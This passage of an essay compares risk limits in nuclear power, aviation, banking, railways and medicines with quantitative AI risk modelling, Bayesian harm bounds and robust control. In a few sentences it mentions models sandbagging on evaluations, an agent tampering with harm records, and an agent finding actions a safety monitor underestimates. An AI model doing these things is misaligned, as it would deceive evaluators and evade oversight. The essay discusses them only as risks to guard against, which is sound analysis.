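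Reckley also describes an approach that the NRC dropped from the final rule. A designer would have identified a bounding accident, one at least as bad as any other, and shown that it would expose people off the site to no more than 2.5 rem in a year. The designer could then have put less effort into estimating how often accidents happen. This kind of worst-case argument is especially useful because the probability of an accident matters little if the greatest possible harm is small enough. It suits small reactors with little radioactive material, and would suit an AI model only if its developer could show that even deliberate misuse would do little damage.

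### Aviation

Aviation regulators require each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would prevent safe flight and landing, to be "extremely improbable". Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that sets the limit at one in a billion per flight hour. The limit applies to each condition separately, so the aircraft as a whole may carry a higher risk.

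Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

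The number therefore began as a comparison with a baseline, since it asks a new aircraft to do no worse than the existing fleet.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so a manufacturer cannot test for the limit directly. Instead, it calculates how the failure rates of individual parts combine, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the parts fail independently. If two channels of a control system each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of the failures disable both channels at once, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

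The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part, gives some protection when such calculations are wrong. European rules already included this requirement, and the FAA added it to its main rule on aircraft systems in 2024, having previously relied on guidance.

Both rules apply only to conditions that someone has classified as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system that could push the nose down relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had given a malfunction of this system a lower classification because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

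### Tolerable risk in the United Kingdom

The UK's Health and Safety Executive set out its approach for nuclear power in 1988 and for industry generally in 2001. It considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, normally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report the same two figures for the public in the UK nuclear regulator's guidance.

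Between these limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In symbols, a company must take the precaution unless

cost > d × value of the harm avoided

where d is a number larger than 1. The regulator has never fixed d. At a public inquiry in the 1980s, it suggested up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was.

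To require improvements to an existing plant beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to find that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It could not normally justify a precaution that costs 2.5 million and prevents harm worth 1 million. A British operator facing a factor of 3 would have to pay for the same precaution, because it costs less than three times the benefit. The British company also has to justify leaving a precaution out, whereas in the US the NRC has to justify requiring it.

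The British test is close to a limit on regret, because a company fails if the regulator finds an available option that would have been better than the one the company chose. But the comparison uses a single set of probabilities, so it ranks options exactly as expected loss would if each unit of harm counted d times. Only the upper limit restricts risk regardless of cost. In November 2025, a government-commissioned review led by the economist John Fingleton found UK nuclear regulation too cautious and called for a more proportionate approach, so the meaning of "reasonably practicable" is still in dispute.

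British operators usually rely on a safety case to show compliance. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the operator must argue otherwise. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the method to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules did not push companies to think about safety as a whole. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that it works and that some critics think it creates false confidence.

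### Banking

From 1996, the international Basel rules let banks base the capital they hold against trading losses on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only in a stated share of cases. The rules set that share at 1% of ten-day periods. Value at risk ignores how large the losses in that 1% could be. Two portfolios can both have a value at risk of $10 million even if one could lose $11 million in a very bad period and the other $1 billion.

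After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The estimates reflect a period of market stress. Adoption has been slow, and in June 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version until January 2027.

The Committee kept value at risk for checking the banks' models because a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. With a 1% measure, there should be two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days, and ten or more suggest that the model is wrong. Checking an average of rare losses takes more data. Banking regulators therefore base the capital requirement on that average, which is the better measure of risk, and test the models with value at risk, which is easier to verify. AI companies make a similar compromise when they test for capabilities instead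 of estimating risk.

A limit on an estimate also gives companies a reason to lower the estimate, which Koessler and colleagues list among the drawbacks of risk thresholds. In January 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit was exceeding its value-at-risk limit. The bank switched to a new model that roughly halved the reported figure, and the unit's trades later lost about $6 billion.

In its stress tests, the US Federal Reserve chooses a severe recession and calculates whether each large bank would still have enough capital at the end of it, without relying on the bank's own probability estimates. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third, and all 22 banks stayed above the minimum capital requirement. The test is worst-case only for the chosen scenario, so a bank could pass it and fail in a different crisis. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing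 its models and scenarios for comment before using them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed this partly because banks could adjust their holdings to suit the test. AI evaluations face the same problem if developers can train a model on the questions.

### Railways and medicines

European rail standards describe a French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system's overall risk must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. "Overall" allows a designer to trade one hazard against another. A driverless metro could have more accidents at the doors if it had sufficiently fewer collisions. EU law allows this comparison as one of three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The others are to follow recognised codes of practice and to estimate the risk directly. For direct estimates, the EU uses a limit of one in a billion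 per operating hour for technical failures that could kill many people.

A comparison can be easier to support than an absolute estimate, because errors that affect both systems partly cancel. If an engineer overestimates how often drivers miss signals, the old and new designs may both look too dangerous, but the engineer may still rank them correctly. However, the approach needs a suitable existing system and treats that system's level of safety as acceptable, whatever it is.

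Drug regulators use a similar comparison when it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo. The company runs a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than a standard one by more than an agreed margin. Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. If the new drug cures 78% and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better, the drug passes. A smaller trial with the same cure rates might give an interval from 13 points worse to 9 points better, and the drug would fail because the company hadn't shown that it was at most 10 points worse.

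The margin also allows gradual decline. If each new drug became the standard for the next, and each was 10 percentage points worse, the cure rate would fall from 80% to 30% in five steps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits this by requiring good evidence that the comparison drug works.

Regulators can also set a margin for added harm. In 2008, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events before approval, and eventually a 30% increase. In 2020, it proposed replacing this requirement after the trials had found no such increase.

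None of these regulators uses minimax regret. The rail and drug rules differ from regret in the strict sense because they compare a new product with one incumbent, which may not be the best option available. They are also based on average performance rather than on the state in which the shortfall is largest.

### Why the numbers come with worst-case rules

One explanation is that nobody can observe very small probabilities, so regulators want some protection that does not depend on estimating them. The nuclear committee's doubts about core-melt estimates and the aviation rule against single failures both support this. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the US goal, although the figure mixes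 different designs and counts three reactors that one tsunami disabled. This record is far too short to check a limit of one in a million.

Nuclear regulators wrote worst-case rules first, when they had no probabilities, and later added numerical goals to judge whether those rules were good enough. In banking, trading losses are frequent enough to check a model against them every year, but supervisors still run stress tests because the next crisis may not resemble the data. Non-inferiority trials can do without a worst-case rule because they measure outcomes that are common among patients. Frontier AI has both of the problems that lead regulators to want such a rule, since its catastrophes would be rare and the systems change quickly.

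### What these industries have that AI lacks

Engineers build a nuclear or aviation risk model from parts, such as pumps, valves and sensors, that fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. They also understand how one failure leads to another. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and measured failure rates for a neural network. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast, and that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models.

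The NRC has not changed its safety-goal policy since 1986. A reactor or an airliner may also run for decades with few major changes, so its record remains relevant. Developers, by contrast, replace frontier models within months, and a good record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

A reactor has one purpose, while a general-purpose model has a vast number of uses, many of which its developer did not plan. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. Nuclear regulators can handle most deliberate attacks under separate security rules, but AI regulators cannot set them aside because people who want to do harm are one of the main sources of catastrophic risk.

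Aviation regulators require evidence of how carefully a manufacturer specified, wrote and tested ordinary software, which resembles AI more closely than a pump does. They do not accept a calculated failure probability in its place. The rules are strictest where an error could be catastrophic. But this method assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they cannot do for the learned weights of a large model.

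Buhl and colleagues use this kind of numerical limit in a sketch of an AI safety case. They treat a model's risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They offer the number only as an illustration, and say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems.

AI regulators may find it easier to copy how the NRC uses its goals than to copy the goals themselves. Koessler and colleagues note that most industries compare risk estimates directly with a threshold, whereas US nuclear regulators use theirs to decide which safety measures to require. An AI regulator could publish an acceptable level of risk and use it to judge whether capability thresholds and required safeguards are strict enough overall. It would still need risk estimates, but a rough estimate can show that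 a set of rules is far too weak even if it is too imprecise to decide whether one model passes. The NRC has used its goals this way since 1990, with estimates that it considered too uncertain for licensing.

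## How well can expected harm be estimated?

Applying a limit on expected harm requires numerical estimates of each harm's probability and size, which Anthropic's verbal ratings don't provide. In 2025, researchers published some of the first detailed estimates of this kind, for cybercrime that uses AI. The estimates are useful for comparing risks and deciding what to test next, but they depend heavily on rare, severe outcomes that nobody can estimate well.

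### Why use an average?

Savage derived expected loss from a short list of axioms about consistent choice. One is that a chooser can rank any two options and that the rankings are not circular. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with their original option and less money.

Another axiom is the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a buyer would want a property whichever party wins the next election, so the buyer should want it now. Someone who breaks this rule might turn the property down today and pay more for it after an election that made no difference to their choice.

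Savage proved that anyone who obeys these axioms, and a few more technical ones, chooses as if they had one probability for each state and were minimising expected loss. The axioms require choices to be consistent but don't require the probabilities to be accurate, so a reviewer who puts the chance of danger at 2% and another who puts it at 40% can both satisfy every axiom. Critics doubt that a chooser with little evidence must be able to rank every pair of options, and some prefer to use a set of probability distributions instead of just one.

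Expected loss also lets a developer weigh harm against benefit, once someone has decided how much harm a given benefit justifies. The total expected harm from several scenarios is the sum of the expected harm from each, even if the scenarios tend to happen together. Adding worst-case losses can overstate the worst total, because the worst cases may not be able to happen at the same time.

An expected-harm estimate can also show how much further testing is worth. The evaluation in the earlier release example wrongly fails 10% of safe models and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones. Without the test, a reviewer who puts the chance of danger at 40% would choose restricted release, for an expected loss of 36. With the test, the reviewer would fully release a model that passed and hold back one that failed, for an expected loss of 27. The test is worth up to 9 units to this reviewer. It is worth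 only 1.4 to a reviewer who starts at 10%, and nothing to one who starts at 2%, who would fully release even a model that failed. Under the worst-case rule, no test in this example has any value, even a perfect one.

### How to build a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

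The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The taxonomies allow 560 combinations, but the researchers left out most of them as implausible or rare.

The second step is to split each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate:

Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

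The third is to estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal a firm's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. The researchers split the attack into the steps below and estimate the probability that the attacker completes each step, given that they completed the previous one.

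| Step | Most likely value | Plausible range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping a control channel open | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
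| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. The researchers assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks a year by each, and about $0.8 million of damage per success, mostly the cost of recovery. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that all ransomware groups would earn about $600 million a year if their members did as well as these, which is reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

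The fourth step is to choose evidence about what an AI system can do. The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of problems from hacking contests, and BountyBench is based on vulnerabilities in real software.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the factors. They answer questions of the form "If this is the hardest task the AI can reliably solve, what is the attacker's chance of completing this step?" Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

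The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of yearly harm rather than a single figure.

A simpler 2025 method by Wisakanto and colleagues, as Murray and colleagues describe it, multiplies just three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm. It sorts the results into bands that each cover one or more orders of magnitude. This method is easier to apply and implies less precision, but it gives less information about which step of an attack a developer should try to block.

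### What the cyber models found

Because experts were scarce, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. If attackers had the best AI of October 2025, these simulated experts put the yearly harm from ransomware attacks on small firms between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), with a most likely value of $103 million. For an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second range is probably the better guide now.

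Suppose a regulator limited the expected harm from this scenario to $500 million a year. The limit applies to the average of the whole distribution, so a wide range does not by itself prevent the regulator from judging whether the limit is met. But the average depends heavily on the top of the range, which experts know least about.

In two of the other scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states, the models estimated that AI *lowered* the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI would hinder these attackers. But part of the apparent fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. They gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which cut off high values and so reduced the average.

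The nine human experts assessed only the small-firm ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed from those of the simulated experts by 6% on average. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which some of the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and present the cyber models as a starting point for criticism.

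### Disagreement over what a test result means

One objection to expected loss is that people start from different probabilities and have no agreed way to settle the difference. Their estimates should converge with enough shared data, but there are no data on AI catastrophes. An earlier pilot suggests that measuring capabilities more carefully may not be enough either.

In a pilot reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a crime group was to succeed at a single step, developing and deploying malware against a large company. The researchers gave the experts a baseline of a 25% chance of success without AI. On average, the experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve even the hardest Cybench tasks.

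The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. For an AI that could solve a contest problem that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, one group gave final estimates of 35–45% and the other gave 27–28%. Members of the first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second group thought contest problems were too tidy to be strong evidence about real malware, which involves many connected difficulties.

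Both groups had the same test results but disagreed about what the results meant. An experiment comparing attackers with and without AI might have settled the disagreement, whereas more contest problems would not have. The pilot was small. Seven experts completed it, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Some participants also felt pushed towards higher numbers because the tasks became steadily harder.

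The best reply to the objection is that verbal ratings such as "low" only hide the disagreement. With numbers, reviewers can at least see where they differ, and sometimes that the difference doesn't change the decision. In the release example, reviewers who estimate 2% and 30% would still make the same choice.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Small errors can compound quickly in a long chain of probabilities. If each of the nine probabilities in the ransomware table is really 1.1 times its estimate, the chance of success is 1.1⁹ times the estimate, or about 15% instead of 6.4%. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are also each twice their estimates, the yearly harm is about 19 times the baseline, or $1.9 billion.

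If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Nine independent errors of about a tenth each would typically change the result by only about a third. The simulation allows for some shared error by drawing all the factors in each run from the same expert, so an optimist's low estimates are used together.

Consulting several experts cannot correct a mistake they all share. For example, evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model may deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). The estimate at every step that relies on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other uncertainty once risk models include it.

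The researchers also did not model some links between factors. For example, more criminals will probably attempt an attack if AI makes it more likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that AI changes nothing and an even chance that it doubles both the number of attackers and their success rate. Each factor rises by half on average, so multiplying the averages gives 2.25 times the original harm. The correct average is 2.5 times, because the two factors rise together.

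Splitting a risk into parts still makes some mistakes easier to catch. The researchers sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for them. They had falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but an error in a single figure for total risk would be much harder to spot.

### Harms too rare to appear in the data

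Expected harm can depend mostly on events that have never happened. Suppose the chance that an incident kills more than x people is x⁻ᵃ, for x of 1 or more. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls slowly as the toll rises. The average is a ÷ (a − 1) deaths per incident if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. That gives 3 deaths if a is 1.5 and 11 if a is 1.1. When a is 1.1, the worst 1% of incidents account for about two-thirds of all expected deaths, and the worst 0.1% for more than half. A record of 100 incidents would probably include none of that worst 0.1%, so an estimate based on it could easily be far too low.

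The economist Martin Weitzman gave this problem its best-known form in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In his "dismal theorem", limited data leave people unsure how widely outcomes can vary. That uncertainty can produce a heavy tail even when the tail would be thin if the spread were known. He also assumed, as many economic models do, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, so society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for a small but certain gain in the future. An expected-harm limit would be useless under these conditions, because every option with such a tail would fail it.

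In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the loss must grow without limit. Society does not spend without limit to avoid small chances of disaster. The average loss is finite if there is a largest possible loss, and Weitzman accepted that some such limit was needed.

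Capping the number of possible deaths greatly changes the estimate for AI. If the tail exponent a is exactly 1, the average number of deaths is infinite without a cap, but about 24 if no more than 8 billion people can die. Incidents that kill between 100 million and 1 billion people contribute as much to this average as those that kill between 10 and 100. With a heavier tail, the average depends mainly on the cap. If a is 0.5, the same cap gives an average of about 179,000 deaths, and a cap 100 times higher would multiply that by ten. People who count the loss of future generations would set a much higher cap, so part of the disagreement is about ethics and can't be settled with data.

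Expected harm can be finite, as the critics say, and still be impossible to estimate from experience. The cyber models have finite averages because the researchers capped every uncertain quantity. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and recommend modelling the tail separately. They suggest that a decision-maker may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount. This probability is easier to interpret than an average but, like value at risk in banking, it doesn't reflect how severe the harm could be beyond that amount.

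### Scenarios nobody listed

A sum over nine scenarios leaves out every other way to cause harm. When choosing the scenarios, the researchers favoured attacks that are already common, which they thought reasonable for a forecast of about a year. That choice is less reasonable for a safety target, since some of the worst outcomes may come from attacks that only AI makes possible.

The standard way to account for routes to harm that a risk model omits is to add a leak term, which is the probability that harm occurs by one of them. Suppose two listed routes have a 1% and a 2% chance of causing harm, independently. The chance that at least one does is just under 3%. A leak of 3% raises the total to 5.9%, so the unlisted routes add about as much risk as the listed ones. Nobody can derive the leak from a benchmark, and the SaferAI researchers set it to zero for simplicity. Anthropic's formula has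 a term for unlisted routes, but someone still has to guess its value.

The cyber models assume that attackers can use an AI's full abilities despite its safeguards, and they leave out defenders' own use of AI. Both choices raise the estimates for the scenarios the models cover, while other omissions lower the estimates. The results are therefore neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum.

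### A bound on the probability of harm

Averaging the probability of harm over several theories of the world can give a low estimate even when the true theory predicts a high one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious estimate, which assumes that one of the theories considered is correct. If all the theories fit the evidence equally well, the safest course is to use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. Otherwise, the estimate should take into account how plausible each theory is.

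In their method, a computer starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates it as data arrive. The updated figure is the posterior weight. When an AI agent proposes an action, each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm. This is an illustrative case:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
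| C | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 6.1%. The cautious method instead finds the theory with the highest figure in that column, C, and uses its probability of harm, 40%. If the limit is 10%, the average would allow the action and the cautious estimate would block it. Blocking it is a mistake if A is true, but if C is true, the average would allow an action with four times the permitted risk.

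Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but they do not show how much data is enough. They assume that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, so the true theory eventually gets the largest weight. The cautious theory's weight times its probability of harm is at least as high as the same product for the true theory. Since the cautious theory has no more weight than the true one, its probability of harm must be at least as high.

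A second result does not assume independent data, which is an unrealistic assumption for an AI agent because its actions affect what it observes. The computer ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is small enough, the true theory will probably always be kept, in which case the estimate is never too low.

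To be 95% sure of this, a developer must set α below 5% of the true theory's prior weight. With 1,024 equally likely theories, that limit is about 0.00005, so even very implausible theories can block an action. A larger α blocks fewer actions but does not give this guarantee. In the table, an α of 0.2 would remove C and give an estimate of 5%, which is lower than the average.

The researchers tested the idea in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the method blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, it blocked little and the agent died often. With intermediate values of α, it performed much like the average. Even a filter that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action,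 because 25 actions at that limit give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A developer that wants to limit total harm therefore needs a much stricter limit on each action.

The guarantee requires the true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, to be on the list from the start with a weight above zero. For a frontier model used by millions of people, this requirement raises the problem of unlisted scenarios again. If no such theory is listed, the computer may settle on the one that best fits the data, which could still be wrong about harm.

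The method also needs information about what counts as harm. The theory that "harm has occurred" and the theory that "someone has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the records become inaccurate, perhaps because the agent has tampered with them. Before then, data cannot distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, the method will probably keep both, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

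In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate such probabilities without pursuing goals of its own and could block dangerous actions by other AI systems. Nobody can calculate the exact weights for theories of realistic size, so a neural network would have to approximate them. The proofs do not cover the network's errors, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

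## What does a worst-case guarantee need?

A limit on worst-case loss requires a set of everything that might go wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to agree on probabilities. The set is usually infinite, so nobody can check it case by case. Engineers who design autopilots and chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades in a field called robust control. They can often prove that a system will stay stable, and its errors small, under every condition in an infinite set. The proof requires an equation for the system, a way to measure how wrong the equation could be, and a limit on that error. Nobody has all of these for a language model, although one part of the theory requires very little knowledge of the system.

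### Feedback, disturbances and model errors

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and acts to bring it closer to a target. Take a drone that should hover at a fixed point. Let xₜ be its offset from that point in metres after t seconds, uₜ the controller's correction and dₜ the push from the wind. With illustrative numbers, its equation is

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + dₜ

Without a correction, any offset grows by 20% every second. If the controller always applies a correction of −0.9xₜ, the equation becomes xₜ₊₁ = 0.3xₜ + dₜ, so the offset shrinks by 70% every second, before adding the wind's effect dₜ.

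The wind is a disturbance, an outside influence on the system. A model error is a mistake in the equation, such as using a growth factor of 1.2 when the true one is 1.5. Liu and Seiler (2023) point out in *Robust Regret Optimal Control* that the two are not equivalent. A limited disturbance can push a stable system only a limited distance, but a model error can make the system unstable. If the drone's true growth factor were 2.1, its offset would grow by 20% a second even with the controller on.

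### Average cost and worst-case gain

Designers usually measure a controller's performance by adding up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. They then have to decide which disturbances to design for.

H2 design assumes that disturbances are random with known statistics, and minimises the average cost. It is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design when the disturbances follow a normal distribution and the controller has only noisy measurements. H-infinity design assumes only that the disturbance has limited energy, meaning the sum of its squares, and minimises the largest possible ratio of cost to disturbance energy. The square root of this largest ratio is the worst-case gain.

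Suppose we penalise only the drone's squared offset from its target. If the wind's pushes are independent and random, with an average square of 1, the average squared offset settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. The worst wind is a steady one. A constant push of 1 metre per second holds the drone 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 metres, from its target, which gives a squared offset of about 2.04. The worst-case gain is therefore 1.43. The average squared offset is lower under random wind because the pushes partly cancel out.

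### The small-gain theorem

The worst-case gain also shows how much model error a system can tolerate. Suppose the drone's true growth factor is 1.2 + δ. The drone then moves as if the original equation were right but it received an extra push of δ times its offset every second. The controlled drone turns a push into an offset at most 1.43 times as large, and the error turns that offset into a new push |δ| times as large. If 1.43 × |δ| is less than 1, the effect shrinks on each trip around the loop and dies away.

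This is an instance of the small-gain theorem. Suppose a stable loop's worst-case gain, measured from where the model error enters to where it acts, is at most γ. The loop then stays stable under every stable model error with a gain below 1/γ. For the drone, 1/γ is 0.7, so the controller keeps it stable for any growth factor below 1.9. At 1.9 the equation becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + dₜ, and the drone never recovers from a gust.

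The theorem covers wrong constants, but also delays and parts of the drone that the designer left out of the equation, as long as the error's gain stays below 0.7. A single calculation therefore covers an infinite set of possible drones. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) applies the theorem to controllers designed from measured data. Its proof requires the estimated model's error times the relevant gain to be below 1/5, a margin that lets it limit the cost as well as keep the system stable.

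Changing the controller increases the tolerance only up to a point. A correction of −1.2xₜ cancels the predicted offset, which lowers the gain to 1 and raises the tolerance to 1. No fixed correction of this kind can do better. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) studies the same equation with a growth factor that can be anywhere between −Δ and Δ. A fixed correction works for the whole range only if Δ is below 1. A controller that learns the factor as it runs can handle any Δ, but if each disturbance can be as large as 1, the lowest peak offset it can guarantee is 1 + Δ. If Δ is 10, the designer has to allow for an offset of 11.

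### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers in the 1970s knew that a controller designed for the best average performance tolerates large errors in its model of the system if it can measure everything relevant about that system. For example, it remains stable even if the system responds to commands only a little more than half as strongly as the model predicts. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no tolerance is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate some quantities from noisy measurements.

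Doyle's example has two variables, of which the controller measures only one. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ the intensity of the random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if it responds to commands more strongly than the model predicts by a fraction of

1 ÷ [(2 + √(4 + q)) × (2 + √(4 + σ))]

An error of about 5.6% is enough when q and σ are both 1, and 0.09% is enough when both are 1,000. Larger values can make the tolerance arbitrarily small. In each case, the controller exactly minimizes the average cost under the model.

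Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of this example in which the controller acts ten times a second. The optimal controller failed if the system responded 0.07% more strongly, or 2% less strongly, than the model predicted. They found a second controller by reinforcement learning, in which a computer improves a policy by trial and error without using the system's equations. Its objective value was within 8.3% of the optimum, and it failed if the response was 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than predicted. A different way of optimising the same objective led to nearly the same weakness, so the fragility came from the objective.

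An average computed under one model doesn't penalise failure when the model is slightly wrong, so an optimiser will choose a solution with a slightly lower average no matter how much less model error it tolerates. This is a serious problem for a safety target based on expected harm under a single description of the world, because the option with the lowest expected harm may depend on that description being almost exactly right.

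A defender of expected loss can reply that the mistake was to use only one model. If the designer had given even a 1% probability to a response 0.1% stronger than predicted, the fragile controller's long-run expected loss would have been infinite, and the optimiser would have rejected it. That seems right, but the designer then needs a list of plausible models, which is also most of what a worst-case method needs.

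*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG controller tolerates some error, though the amount depends on the system, so Doyle's result doesn't mean that all of them are fragile. Within that range, the extra cost grows at most with the square of the error. Doyle himself advised that engineers must test the tolerance of each design.

Engineers still run into this problem. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports that, for the LIGO detectors, every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor stability margin. The paper therefore minimises the average noise subject to an H-infinity limit. Nuclear and banking regulators also combine an average with a worst-case rule.

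### What the guarantee costs

A worst-case guarantee covers only the errors in the set the designer chose. In a Boeing 747 example, Liu and Seiler let the error's effect reach 60% of the control command, and for simplicity they used the same figure for slow and fast movements. In another example, they allowed 20% for slow changes and up to 300% for very fast ones. The guarantee no longer applies if the real error is larger than the set allows, but if the set is much larger than it needs to be, the controller loses performance by guarding against errors that cannot happen.

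The small-gain theorem can also be too conservative because it uses only the size of an error. If the drone's true growth factor were 0, δ would be −1.2, which is outside the guaranteed range. The controlled drone would still be stable, because its equation would be xₜ₊₁ = −0.9xₜ + dₜ.

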